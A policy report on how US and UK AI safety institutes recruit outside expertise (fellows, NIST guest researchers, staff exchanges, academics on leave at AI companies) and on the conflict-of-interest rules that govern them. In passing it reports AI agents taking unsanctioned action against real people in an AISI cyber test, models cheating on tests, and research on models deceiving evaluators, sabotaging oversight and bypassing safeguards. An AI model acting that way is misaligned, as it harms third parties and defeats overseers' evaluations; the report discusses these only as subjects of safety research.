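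Without donor-funded experts, government offices may rely on advice from the companies themselves. Five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, about one twenty-sixth as much. The comparison understates a fellow's importance, because a fellow may write the briefing that a senator reads before a meeting the lobbyist had to request. Still, an office with no expert of its own will struggle to judge what lobbyists tell it, and a fellow whose views are known can help with that.

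Zwetsloot himself says that fellowships are not a long-term solution and that the government needs permanent staff with this expertise. Until it has them, offices could take fellows from programmes with different donors and ask each programme how it chose its candidates. Independent selection boards would also help, if donors do not choose their members.

A testing centre would need to be stricter than a Senate office about who funds its fellows. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has already hosted Horizon fellows, and a free senior researcher would be attractive to a centre with such a small budget. But a fellow there could help judge the products of a handful of companies, and a donor may own shares in one of them. CAISI would need to know who the donors were and what they owned before it gave the fellow a model to test, and that could be impossible if the money came through a donor-advised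 fund.

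## Visiting scientists and staff exchanges between safety institutes

CAISI can also work with guest researchers, whom it neither employs nor pays. Its parent agency, NIST, has long hosted such visitors. Governments have promised to let their safety institutes lend each other staff, but actual moves are much harder to document.

### Guest researchers at NIST

Physics Today reported that NIST had about 4,140 visiting associates at its two main campuses in 2026, compared with about 3,360 staff. NIST uses "associate" for almost anyone who works there without being on its payroll, so not all of them are scientists. NIST's *0693-0067 NAIS Supporting Statement 2024* (2024), which explains how the agency admits associates, lists contractors who build and maintain its facilities among them.

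A guest researcher usually needs a willing collaborator rather than a vacancy. Under the procedure in NIST's *Guest Researchers* (2009), an American scientist proposes an idea to one of the agency's laboratory divisions. If the division is interested, it writes a short description of the joint work, asks the laboratory's director to approve it and arranges an agreement. The scientist can be self-employed or have almost any sponsor, expressly including for-profit companies. An OpenAI engineer, who cannot come to CAISI on an IPA assignment, could therefore apply as a guest researcher.

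Foreign scientists also need a NIST researcher who will work with them. NIST's Foreign Guest Researcher Program lets them bring funding from their home employer, an intergovernmental programme or an independent grant. NIST sometimes adds an allowance for living costs. It apparently tightened the limits on foreign researchers in early 2026 and then relaxed them, according to Boulder Reporting Lab (2026).

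Before a visitor arrives, the host division sets the length of the stay, draws up a work plan and decides whether a security investigation is necessary. The papers then go through the division's managers, the office that handles domestic or foreign associates, and the security office. Nobody gets access to NIST's buildings or systems without this approval. If NIST decides a visitor does not need vetting, that person gets no badge or computer access and is escorted at all times on campus. This arrangement would be of little use to someone who tests AI models, since nearly all of that work happens on computers. For other visitors, computer access lasts as long as the agreement, which NIST typically extends a year at a time.

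NIST's *Domestic Associate Agreement* (2015) requires visitors to give up any claim to government pay for their work, unless they are already federal employees or have federal funding. An older version of the form, the *Domestic Guest Researcher Agreement* (2010), also let the agency, the visitor or the visitor's employer end the arrangement at any time.

Visitors, or their employers, own anything they invent alone, but the US government gets a free licence to use it. If a visitor and NIST staff invent something together, both sides own it. Software they write together has no copyright in the United States, so a company whose engineer helped CAISI write a testing tool could not use US copyright law to stop a competitor from copying it.

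The agreement also does not keep research results confidential. Most academics would welcome that, but it is awkward for tests of unreleased models, whose developers expect secrecy. NIST deals with this by barring guest researchers, unless it approves an exception, from projects that could involve another organisation's trade secrets, as a test of an unreleased model almost certainly would. The same clause covers projects that might create intellectual property. Read literally, that includes much ordinary research, so NIST presumably grants exceptions fairly often.

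Without an exception, a guest researcher at CAISI could still study open-weight models, write public tests or improve the statistics behind the centre's results. This work is useful, but it wouldn't give a university scientist early access to closed models.

Organisations that want confidentiality can instead sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with NIST. Almost any company, university or nonprofit can sign one. Its researchers may then work at NIST as "research associates", and NIST researchers may work at the partner's site. NIST must protect any confidential information it accepts, and can withhold joint results for up to a year, or up to five years in extraordinary cases. An AI company would probably prefer this to a guest-researcher agreement, but its researchers would have the same conflict of interest as any other company visitors.

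### CAISI's call for experts

NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, published on 19 December 2025, invited people to work with the centre through federal jobs, guest-researcher arrangements or collaborations with nonprofits. CAISI wanted software engineers, AI researchers and experts in cybersecurity, biosecurity, structural biology and measurement. People could register their interest through a short form.

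Several of the projects CAISI described looked suitable for guest researchers because they did not obviously require access to company secrets. One would check whether benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare AI models, are statistically valid. Another would examine how reliably one AI model can score another's answers. CAISI also planned "uplift studies", which measure how much more people get done with AI than without it.

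The form was separate from any job application. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* advertised a post for an AI research scientist at $120,579 to $195,200 a year. Applications opened on 4 December and closed on the 29th, so anyone who first heard of CAISI through the general call had ten days to apply for the job.

The clearest result on the nonprofit side came three months later, on 27 March, when NIST's *Announcement* (2026) reported that CAISI had signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for analysing data without its owner handing it over. The two planned to study how to test AI systems when the model, the data or the test questions have to stay secret. The announcement does not connect the agreement with the December call, and the two sides may have been talking before the call.

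In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. It was the company's first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Joint projects like this can bring outside expertise to CAISI without giving anyone a post there.

The other two routes have produced fewer visible results. By 30 September 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISI* stated that none of the centre's six teams was hiring. One team still took part in a research associateship scheme run through the National Academies, with application rounds in February and August. CAISI does not appear to have publicly named any guest researcher recruited through the call.

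In autumn 2026 NIST also listed nearly 60 openings for associates across the agency. A few involved AI, including one on the uncertainty of machine-learning models, but none was labelled as a CAISI post. This is only weak evidence that the centre had no visitors, because guest researchers can approach a team directly instead of answering an advertisement.

CAISI was also poorly placed to organise visits during these months. It lost a director within days of hiring him in April, and his successor resigned a few months later, according to ABC News. Other people also left, and the centre stopped publishing its research. The halt in publishing could deter academics in particular, because NIST pays guest researchers no salary and a published paper is often a large part of what they and their universities get from the visit.

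### Agreements to exchange staff

Exchanges between safety institutes avoid one of the main difficulties of borrowing staff from companies, because the visitor's employer does not sell the models the visitor will help test. The visitor still works for a foreign government, so the host has to decide which secrets it can share.

Britain and the United States promised such exchanges early, when their institutes signed an agreement in April 2024 to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and "enable expert talent transfers", in the words of AISI. The two institutes reported on their joint tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. In July 2026 they jointly assessed the hacking abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

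The talent transfers were clearly a much less visible part of the partnership than the tests. AISI's blog, where it announces its research and partnerships, goes back to February 2024, and none of its headlines or summaries mentions staff moving to or from the American centre. A visit by one or two people might not have merited a post, so an exchange may have taken place without being announced.

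AISI's agreement with Australia, signed on 25 May 2026, is even less definite. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says that it will "open the door to staff exchanges", but gives no numbers, dates or terms of pay. The Australian Government announced the same agreement without mentioning staff exchanges. It listed three aims: to share information, do joint research and support an international network of institutes that test AI. Britain may have cared more about exchanges, or its press office may simply have included a detail that Australia's left out.

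The Australian institute was still being set up when ministers signed. A new institute has few people to lend, but it could gain a lot from an experienced tester who helped it choose equipment and train its first recruits. If exchanges start, they may run mostly from London to Canberra at first. AISI would lose someone useful for several months and would probably want Australia to cover at least part of the cost.

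Germany decided to found an AI safety and security institute only on 8 June 2026, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). Three weeks later, it issued a joint statement with Britain. Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security* summarises the areas of cooperation as research, testing and international standards. Because the decision was so recent, the German institute probably had few staff to exchange that summer.

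The institutes' cooperation with other countries is also easiest to see in shared research and meetings. In 2024, the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* announced closer collaboration between the two countries' institutes. The UK government's *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership* says the British and Japanese institutes will work together through the same international network that Australia supports. The network met in Seoul in July 2026 to discuss good practice in testing. Specialists can compare methods at such meetings, but they return to their own institutes within days.

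The European Union has a standard arrangement for longer stays, the secondment of national experts. These are usually civil servants whose own governments keep paying them while they work for the European Commission. The Commission's AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for the most capable models, can take on such experts. Two institutes that have signed only a general memorandum would have to negotiate most of the terms of a secondment before exchanging staff.

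### Visits compared with joint projects

Institutes can do a lot together without sending anyone abroad. AISI gives away much of its testing software, and in June 2026 it released more of its evaluation tools. An institute in another country can download them, run the same tests and compare the results by video call. This is cheaper than moving a scientist and their family for a year, and both institutes keep their full staff.

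A visitor can learn details that are rarely published. For example, in 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its cybersecurity tests. It later described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Another institute could learn the main lessons from those accounts, but someone who had spent the same months with AISI's engineers would also know which fixes they had tried and abandoned, and how much each one slowed testing.

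Visiting in person also helps when material cannot leave the building. If a developer allows an institute to test a model only on the institute's secure computers, a partner abroad may see only the final scores. A visitor with the right permissions could read the model's answers and notice that it had misunderstood a question or found a way to cheat. OpenMined's software could help by letting outsiders run tests on models and data that they never receive. It would help less with learning how the host's staff decide which results to believe.

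A visiting scientist without the right permissions may learn little more than a partner on a video call. Under NIST's standard agreement, a guest researcher at CAISI could easily sit a few desks from a team testing an unreleased model and be barred from the project. It would be sensible for the visitor and host to agree on any exceptions to those terms before the visitor moves to Washington or San Francisco.

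Guest researchers also have no formal authority over the centre's staff or decisions. Their agreement gives them a place to work on a particular project. A professor who wants to run a series of model tests for CAISI would therefore do better as an IPA assignee, who can lead a team. Guest-researcher status suits someone who has their own funding and a narrower question.

Cost also favors part-time visits, and NIST's form has a space for the visitor's schedule of attendance. If the $260,000-a-year professor from the earlier example came full-time as a guest researcher without federal funding, the university or an outside grant would have to pay the whole amount. One day a week would cost about $52,000 a year, which a research grant might cover.

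## Academics on leave at AI companies

University scientists who want to study unreleased models can also work for the companies that build them. Many keep their university post while they are away, making the university the home organisation and the company the host. OpenAI and Anthropic have both brought in academics this way to work on safety.

### Sabbaticals, unpaid leave, dual appointments and visiting posts

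The common arrangements differ mainly in how much of the university job continues. Terms vary by university and contract, but the usual ones are as follows.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Usual length | Who owns the work | Teaching and students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabbatical | University, at full or part salary, sometimes with a supplement from the company | A semester or a year | Company, for work done for it | No teaching, but supervision of doctoral students usually continues |
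| Unpaid leave | Company | A year at a time, often with a limit of two | Company | No teaching, and supervision only by agreement |
| Part-time dual appointment | Each employer, for its share of the time | Renewable or open-ended | Divided by agreement | Both continue at a reduced level |
| Visiting researcher or faculty fellow | University, with a fee or part salary from the company | A few months to several years | Usually the company, for work on its projects | Both mostly continue |

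Ownership of inventions is most complicated in a dual appointment, because universities and companies both tend to require staff to sign them over. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, for example, works part-time for both Harvard and OpenAI, and his Harvard web page lists grants from the National Science Foundation, DARPA and the Department of Energy. If he had an idea while working on one of those grants and OpenAI wanted to use it, someone would have to establish whose time and money had produced it.

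Job titles can be misleading. In a 2023 interview, the host of the podcast AXRP introduced Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin as a "visiting scientist" at OpenAI. Aaronson was on leave from his university at the time and has described himself as a temporary contractor to the company.

Visiting posts can last longer than a leave. Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, lists on his CV three years as a faculty fellow at the company Element AI and about two as a visiting researcher at Google Brain, all while he was a Toronto professor. At Google he contributed to JAX, a free software library for machine-learning research, so outsiders could use at least some of his work there.

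### Scott Aaronson at OpenAI

Aaronson is best known for his work on quantum computing. In 2022 readers of his blog asked what it would take for him to work on AI alignment. Jan Leike of OpenAI saw his answer and recruited him. Aaronson's blog post *OpenAI!* announced that June that he would take a one-year leave and spend it mostly at home in Texas. He kept 30 per cent of his time for the university's quantum centre and his students and postdocs. He signed a non-disclosure agreement but said he would keep writing about AI safety in general.

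He did not teach his quantum information course that year, and wrote that the students who had counted on it "gave me more pause than anything else". He advised one of them to wait for the 2023–24 academic year. The leave was later extended to two years, so he may not have taught the course then either.

OpenAI wanted to know what computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are to solve, could contribute to AI safety. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, based on a talk he gave to an AISI workshop in October 2025, Aaronson recalls that the company was most excited about how a weak but trustworthy checker, such as a person, could force a far more capable AI to tell the truth. Complexity theory has famous theorems about weak checkers and powerful provers, but they apply only to precise mathematical statements, and nobody knows how to express "this AI will do what I want" as one. Aaronson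 still hopes for progress on this.

Aaronson's best-known result from the leave was a way to watermark text, which he devised before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and then picking one at random. Aaronson's method replaces the random pick with one that depends on a secret key. Each word keeps the same probability, so the writing does not get worse, but anyone with the key can check whether a text matches it too closely to be a coincidence.

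Suppose a model considers "big" and "large" equally likely, and the key determines which word it uses. A human writer would match the key half the time, and would match it on ten such choices in a row in only about one in 1,000 texts (2¹⁰ is 1,024). The method fails when there is only one good way to continue, because the key then cannot affect the choice. A student can also defeat it by asking for an essay in French and running it through a translation program.

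OpenAI never deployed the watermark. Aaronson says the company worried, among other things, that customers would hate the idea and switch to a competitor. Google DeepMind has since put a very similar scheme into its Gemini models, but it gives few people access to the detector, so most teachers cannot use it to check essays. Other academics, including Barak, have taken the theory further than Aaronson did.

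Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who had recruited and supervised Aaronson, resigned in May 2024, before he left, and OpenAI split up their team. Aaronson's *Openness on OpenAI*, written that month, was still fairly favorable to the company. He had found its staff "dead serious" about getting AI right, and had never come across a room where people laughed at those who believed the talk about safety. He admitted that he had mostly met people who cared about safety. When a reader replied that OpenAI would hardly have let him into such a room, Aaronson conceded that he could not rule out that one existed.

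He returned to Texas as planned and has a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) to build a group that applies theoretical computer science to alignment. He says that after a few years in the field he has no systematic answer to what theory can contribute, only a collection of problems on which it has helped or might help.

### David Duvenaud and Roger Grosse at Anthropic

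Duvenaud worked at Anthropic from June 2023 to October 2024, on what the University of Toronto calls an "extended sabbatical". He led a team of five that designed tests to meet a commitment in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the development of more capable models to safety measures. The commitment concerned the integrity of the company's evaluations, which a model could undermine by deceiving the people running them.

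He continued to publish while working at a closed company. His CV lists a 2024 paper on whether models could sabotage human oversight, and others on flattery by chatbots and a way to get around their safeguards. Safety research may be unusual in this respect, because a company can publish it without revealing how to build a better model, and often gains credit for doing so.

Duvenaud is back in Toronto and has changed subject. He now works mainly on how to keep governments and other institutions serving people once AI can do most human work, according to MATS's *David Duvenaud*. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he started partly by asking people at several AI companies what would happen after they built an AI that followed instructions. He expected governments to demand control of it. He thinks companies can help monitor such problems but no single company can solve them,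 and he credits tenure with letting him work on them.

Roger Grosse lists his Toronto professorship and his post on Anthropic's Alignment Science team as current jobs, so he has not taken a leave in the ordinary sense, or at least not one that has ended. The arrangement is at least two years old, because Schmidt Sciences' *Roger Grosse* names both institutions in its record of his 2024 fellowship. Neither profile explains how he divides his time or who pays for which part of it.

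He might want both jobs because of his research on training data attribution, which means finding the training examples that caused a model to behave in a particular way. A university researcher can try this on a small open model, but only the developer has the training data and parameters of a leading closed one.

### Boaz Barak at Harvard and OpenAI

Harvard's *Catalyst Professorship fosters collaboration with the private sector* (2026) describes a part-time post that the university created in 2024 for distinguished senior professors who keep teaching but also want to work in industry. By May 2026 Harvard had appointed three people: Barak, the applied mathematician Michael Brenner, who also works at Google, and a stem cell scientist who works at Vertex Pharmaceuticals.

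The announcement does not mention a time limit. Harvard's *Chapter 7B* sets a normal term of five years, renewable if the dean approves, for part-time professors of the practice, an older category for people whose main job is elsewhere. These professors can vote in the faculty and on most departmental business, but not on tenure-track appointments. Without a similar restriction on Catalyst professors, a department with several of them could have people on AI companies' payrolls helping to decide whom it hires.

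Barak was already on OpenAI's technical staff, working on safety, when his part-time appointment began in autumn 2025. That term he taught a new Harvard course on AI safety to 65 students. In the evaluation published by Harvard (2025), students gave the course an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. Only 44 responded, and students who choose a specialised course tend to like its subject, so the score is modest evidence of good teaching and better evidence that a professor with a second job can still run a popular course.

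Barak ran the Harvard course again in 2026, and his blog has notes on its guest lectures. John Schulman, who had worked with Aaronson at OpenAI, spoke on how to reward models during training. The economist Chad Jones co-taught a class on the economics of AI. Jones is one of two Stanford business school professors who are away this academic year, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026).

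Doctoral students may lose more than undergraduates from such an arrangement, because they need the same adviser for about five years, while a university can replace a lecture course within a term. Barak writes on his web page that he is not looking for new students or postdocs to advise on his own, but might co-advise them with a colleague.

### How many academics move, and how many return

A rough count by The Atlantic found more than 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 爱范儿, reports this figure alongside the results of a 2026 working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The paper tracked the careers of about 42,000 AI researchers in the United States.

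About 70 per cent of academics who moved to companies were still in industry five years later, but this includes people who resigned and never meant to go back. The rate of return among academics on leave should be higher than this figure suggests, since people who want to come back have more reason to ask for leave.

The pay gap between companies and universities makes returning expensive. Over the period studied, the annual income of the best-paid 1 per cent of AI researchers in companies rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million, while that of the best-paid 1 per cent in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. A professor who moved between those two levels for a two-year leave would earn about $3.1 million extra and take an 80 per cent pay cut on returning. Few academics on leave earn that much, but the gap at the top has grown from about $300,000 to $1.5 million, so academics who begin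 a leave now will find it harder to return than those who began one in 2016.

Researchers under 40 were about six times as likely to leave universities as older ones. Many of them would not have had tenure, so they had less secure jobs to return to. Companies also recruit many people before they take a university post. Stanford's AI Index found that 40.9 per cent of new AI doctoral graduates went into industry in 2011 and 41.6 per cent into academia. By 2022, 70.7 per cent went into industry and 20 per cent into academia. Stricter limits on leave would not affect those departures, which probably matter more to universities in the long run than the loss of a few dozen famous professors.

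Professors' departures for AI companies sped up in 2026, according to reporting by The Information relayed in 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said academics should learn things in industry and bring them back to their students. But he expects most of his colleagues who went to AI labs on leave to stay there, because it would be very hard to give up a company's computers and go back to graduate students with little equipment.

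Aaronson and Duvenaud both returned to their universities, which is some evidence against Gonzalez's prediction. But they began their leave in 2022 and 2023, and both had research they wanted to do at a university. It is too early to tell whether his prediction will hold for the 2026 group, which includes Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California, who went to Google DeepMind on sabbatical in March, and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford, who joined Meta in July. It was unclear whether Koyejo would continue teaching.

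The effect on open research is easier to see in particular cases than in the statistics. A doctoral student whom Koyejo advised had built Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model, and Jain had worked on training methods for small open models. Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college, fears that such losses will weaken Western open models against Chinese ones. According to the 爱范儿 article, academic laboratories built about 65 per cent of large machine-learning models on their own in the early 2010s and less than 10 per cent in the 2020s. Most of that fall probably comes from the cost of computing, which would have priced universities out even if every professor had stayed.

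In Duvenaud's experience, computer scientists who expect AI to match human abilities soon have mostly gone to companies, and those who remain in universities tend to dismiss the idea. He is generalising from the people he knows, and he is himself an exception. If he is right, a government that asks university departments for independent advice on AI will hear mostly from sceptics, because companies have hired most of the people who disagree with them.

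### Influence and independence

Academics who take these jobs usually say they want access to the companies' resources. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who joined Google DeepMind, said she needed its data, computing power and budget to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jacob Tsimerman, a Toronto mathematician who won the Fields Medal in July 2026, gave a similar reason for going to OpenAI. He thought the best place to work on AI safety was inside a machine-learning lab, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. BetaKit described him as leaving the university, but the podcast TOE, which interviewed him in August, called the move temporary.

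Access helps with some research, as Grosse's work suggests, but it does not guarantee influence over the company. Duvenaud's tests met a commitment that Anthropic had already made publicly, so the company needed someone to do the work. OpenAI might have lost customers by using Aaronson's watermark, and it did not deploy it. An academic who wants to change what a company does should probably find out before joining whether it has promised to act on the results.

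Money could also make visiting academics less willing to criticise their hosts. When a reader mentioned reports that OpenAI made departing staff sign restrictive agreements or forfeit their equity, Aaronson replied that he had no equity because he was a temporary contractor, and that he never wanted to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Barak and Grosse are members of technical staff, a job that often comes with restricted stock units, but neither has said publicly whether he holds any.

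Both academics who returned have since spoken frankly about the companies that hosted them. While still at OpenAI, Aaronson mentioned only a "long delay" in deploying the watermark. He gave the commercial reason after he left, although the company may not have decided when he wrote the earlier post. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic does some good by calling out more reckless companies, but is also "bad" because it does almost the same thing and creates many of the same dangers. He made the comparison while discussing Workshop Labs, a start-up he was advising, so he seems willing to criticize companies he works with.

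Barak also writes in public while at OpenAI. One post on his blog, which he labels as his own opinion, discusses mass surveillance and the limits that AI companies should set. Readers can't see what he decides to leave out, and with a dual appointment that has no end date, they may never get the franker account that a former employee can give. A dual appointment is better for students than a two-year absence, but a leave that ends is better for anyone who wants independent criticism of AI companies.

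*Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026) argues that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern AI as companies draw professors and students out of universities. Shorter visits might reduce that risk. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) describes a plan to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with people who develop the most advanced models. Coefficient Giving is providing an initial $10 million, so the visitors need not depend on an AI company for their pay. The institute's scientific director, Tsimerman, is also on leave at OpenAI, so the scheme is not completely separate from the companies.

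A dual appointment could also cause trouble for a government safety institute that borrows staff from universities. A professor who works part-time for an AI company might still qualify for an IPA assignment through the university, so CAISI would have to ask about the other employer before letting the professor test a model.

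## Conflict-of-interest rules before, during and after an assignment

The American and British governments restrict what people on temporary assignments may own, who may pay them, which work they may do and what they may do afterwards. The main American rules are criminal statutes (sections 203 to 209 of Title 18 of the United States Code) that depend on precise definitions. The British rules are mostly codes and guidance that managers apply case by case.

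A hypothetical example can show how the rules fit together. Ruth is a safety researcher at Larkfield, an AI developer with publicly traded shares. In December 2025, Larkfield awarded her 4,800 restricted stock units, which vest in 12 quarterly instalments of 400, starting in March 2026. She takes unpaid leave for all of 2027 to work at CAISI as a federal employee on a federal salary. At $150 a share, the four instalments that vest that year are worth $240,000.

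### What she may own

Ruth can usually keep her Larkfield shares. Some agencies ban particular holdings, but federal law mostly restricts employees' work rather than their property. Section 208 makes it a crime for employees to participate personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect their financial interests. A particular matter is a decision or action focused on specific parties or an identifiable group, such as the companies that build frontier models.

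If Ruth has sold nothing, she has 4,800 vested and unvested shares worth $720,000. If a critical test report cut Larkfield's share price by 5 per cent, she would lose $36,000, which is more than two months' pay at the top of CAISI's advertised range.

Ruth could sell the 1,600 shares that vested before her leave, but not the 3,200 that have yet to vest. Section 208 also counts the financial interests of an employee's spouse, minor children and outside employer as the employee's own. Ruth still formally works for Larkfield, so she would have a conflict even if she gave up the unvested shares and owned no others. An agreement to return to the company counts too, so to end the tie completely, she would have to resign without a promise of her old job.

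IPA assignees come under the same statute, because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act treats even a person on detail as an agency employee under sections 203, 205, 207, 208 and 209. A professor on assignment therefore has to count the university's financial interests as well as her own. A federal ethics regulation lets people on leave from universities work on general matters that affect their university only as one of many. No matching exemption covers people on leave from companies.

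In Britain, Ruth would have to declare her interests before starting a secondment or fixed-term job. The UK government's *Declaration and management of outside interests* (2024) lists shares in any business in which the person's team, directorate or, where appropriate, department has an interest. It also covers previous jobs, outside work, and the relevant interests of close family and friends. Managers have to consider potential and perceived conflicts as well as actual ones. A conflict is perceived if a reasonable person could think the interest affected the official's judgement, even if it did not.

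The British definition is broader than section 208's, but its enforcement is weaker. The guidance makes the appointment conditional on resolving any conflict, but Ruth's line manager, who may also be the person who most wants her on the team, would usually decide whether her shares mattered and what to do about them. In difficult cases, the guidance suggests asking a colleague or the personnel director.

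The Civil Service Code also applies to secondees, and it bars officials from using their position, or information they learn in it, to further their own or anyone else's private interests. A secondee from Larkfield who was lenient when assessing its model would clearly break the Code. But a secondee's home organisation normally handles discipline, so the company that gained from the breach would decide on the penalty. AISI's own remedy would be to end the secondment.

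### Who may pay her

Section 209 bans outside pay for federal work, and both the payer and the recipient can go to prison for violating it. Larkfield therefore could not make up the difference between Ruth's federal salary and her old one.

The exception that lets a university or nonprofit keep paying an IPA assignee does not cover payments from third parties. If an AI company offered a professor $50,000 a year to make an assignment at CAISI more attractive, the company and the professor would both risk breaking section 209.

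Section 203 bars federal employees from taking money for representing someone else before the government, even if another person does the representing. It usually applies to lawyers and lobbyists who share their firm's fees. It would affect an assignee who kept a stake in a consultancy that lobbied agencies, but probably not Ruth.

Her vesting shares raised a harder question, which OPM put to the Justice Department in January 2026. OPM had an oral answer by 4 February, and the written version followed on 3 March. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026) concludes that Tech Force members on leave may generally keep receiving such shares.

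The opinion is based on OPM's model case, in which a diversified, publicly traded company had awarded standard stock units before anyone discussed Tech Force with the employee. The units would vest during the unpaid leave on the same dates as during any other leave. OPM also asked the department to assume that the employee would stay out of any matter affecting the company.

OPM accepted that the shares were outside pay to a federal employee, so the only dispute was whether they were pay *for* government service. Under the department's earlier opinions, that requires an "intentional, direct link" between the payment and the government job, which the department assesses using six factors. The table shows how these factors apply to OPM's assumed facts, and how they might apply if the employee went to CAISI instead of a large department.

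| Factor | OPM's assumed facts | At a small testing centre |
|---|---|---|
| Dealings between the company and the agency | The company has a contract with the agency, but probably not a dominant one | The centre relies on a few developers for early access to models |
| Employee's power to help the company | Discrete technology projects below policymaking level, with recusal | Test results could directly help or harm the company, so recusal has to cover more |
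| Company's stated intent | Written confirmation that it is not paying for government service | Could be the same |
| Other signs of its motive | Award made about a year earlier under a standard policy | Could be the same, unless the company made a special award |
| Whether people outside government get the same benefit | Shares also vest during medical, parental and other leave | Could be the same |
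| Whether the payment depends on government service | Amounts and dates fixed in December 2024 | Could be the same |

The department gave most weight to the last three factors. It reasoned that the employee had earned the units by December 2024 and that the company was only counting the government year towards the vesting schedule. It compared this with its 1976 advice that a company could count a White House Fellow's fellowship year towards seniority, and so towards longer holidays later, but could not ordinarily give the fellow paid holiday "earned" during that year.

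In a more recent precedent, Stanford University let a professor keep a cheap mortgage while on leave for a government job. The department approved this in 2022 because the benefit followed automatically from the leave. It treated vesting the same way. Larkfield might be able to choose whether to grant Ruth leave, but once it did, it would have no further choice about her shares.

This is a sensible reading of the statute, but the units are not clearly "earned" already, because Ruth receives each instalment only if she still works for Larkfield on the vesting date. OPM itself told the department that the units were meant partly to retain staff, and the opinion concedes that vesting is a closer question than seniority for holidays. The 2027 instalments may not be payment for Ruth's government service, but they give her a reason to maintain her ties to Larkfield during it. Section 209 allows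 this, so any resulting conflict of interest has to be handled under section 208.

The opinion also gives employees on leave only limited assurance that they may keep their shares. It finds no violation "as a facial matter", meaning that the arrangement is not unlawful in itself but could be in a particular employee's case. New units granted during the government year could be unlawful, as could a discretionary award made shortly before or after the company nominated the employee. The department advised OPM to tell companies to make such awards before deciding on nominations.

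If a company has only ever granted leave for family reasons and government service, its record suggests some preference for government service, although the department no longer treats this as decisive. Larger benefits for government leave would be a bigger problem. The Office of Legal Counsel warned that the model company's health insurance for people on civic leave might break the rule if people on leave for other jobs did not get the same coverage.

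The department did not examine complicated executive packages or stock units at start-ups, which sometimes pay staff in shares to save cash. Many experienced AI researchers could have one or the other. The department also did not decide whether a separate exception for company benefit plans might cover vesting shares. If Ruth worked at a three-year-old developer that had designed her pay package individually, she could not safely rely on the opinion.

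OPM saw the ruling as removing an "existential" obstacle. Three days later, Kupor argued that almost anyone the government wanted to recruit from the private sector would have deferred pay, and that restructuring it would be complex. He also noted that the opinion binds the executive branch. It does not bind the courts, but an employee who followed it would be unlikely to face prosecution under the same reading of the law.

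Richard Painter, the former White House ethics lawyer, was more worried about section 208, where the opinion mostly assumed that problems would not arise. "That's where the danger is," he told Nextgov/FCW. He thought it was hard to know how easily people could recuse themselves until someone had settled what work they would do, and he did not want an ethics lawyer to have to "babysit" them. Michael Fallings, a lawyer at a firm that handles public-sector cases, asked whether someone employed by both a company and the government would be more loyal to one of them. Cynthia Brown of CREW suggested that company employees should leave their jobs if they wanted to work for the government.

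OPM replied that the opinion gave "much-needed clarity" on deferred pay and would help agencies recruit. That reply addresses section 209, but Painter's objection was about section 208. The critics are right that the opinion settled the easier problem, though Kupor has the stronger argument on pay, because taking away shares awarded years earlier would deter many people and would not end their tie to the company.

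Britain has no similar general ban on outside pay for secondees, because a secondment depends on the home organisation paying them. The Civil Service's *Secondment Agreement*, an older guide with template contracts, says departments should not normally reimburse bonuses or other variable pay. The Welsh Government does not have to reimburse allowances or benefits unrelated to the secondee's temporary work, but it lets the home organisation keep providing them. A British secondee from Larkfield could therefore receive her full salary, a bonus and new shares from the company during her year at AISI. She would have to declare the financial interest, and her manager would have to decide what she could safely work on.

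### Which work she must avoid

The Justice Department's opinion lets Ruth receive her 2027 shares, but section 208 still bars her from testing Larkfield's models because her work could affect the shares' value. A finding that Larkfield's next model was dangerous could delay a release, worry customers and lower the value of the company. The shares can still be lawful pay, because section 209 depends on why Larkfield gives them to her.

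Work involving Larkfield's competitors is less clearly a conflict. A report that a rival's model was easy to misuse might lead customers to switch to Larkfield. Section 208 requires a close causal link between the government's action and the financial effect, so a remote or speculative effect would not disqualify Ruth, but the link could be close in a market with only a few leading developers. A testing standard for all frontier models could also affect Larkfield, and it could count as a particular matter because so few companies make such models.

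Section 2635.502 of the government-wide ethics rules, on impartiality, covers conflicts of interest even if they don't involve money. It applies to matters with specific parties, such as a contract or a test of one company's model. Federal employees should not work on such a matter if a party is someone close to them or an employer from the past year, and a reasonable person who knew the facts would doubt their impartiality. The agency can authorise them to take part anyway, but this authorisation does not override section 208. The regulation explicitly covers people on detail under the IPA.

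Because the two rules differ, someone who resigns is much more useful to a testing centre than someone on leave. The table compares Ruth's situation on leave with her situation if she had resigned, sold her shares and forfeited the rest. The last column covers a professor on an IPA assignment who has no ties to an AI company.

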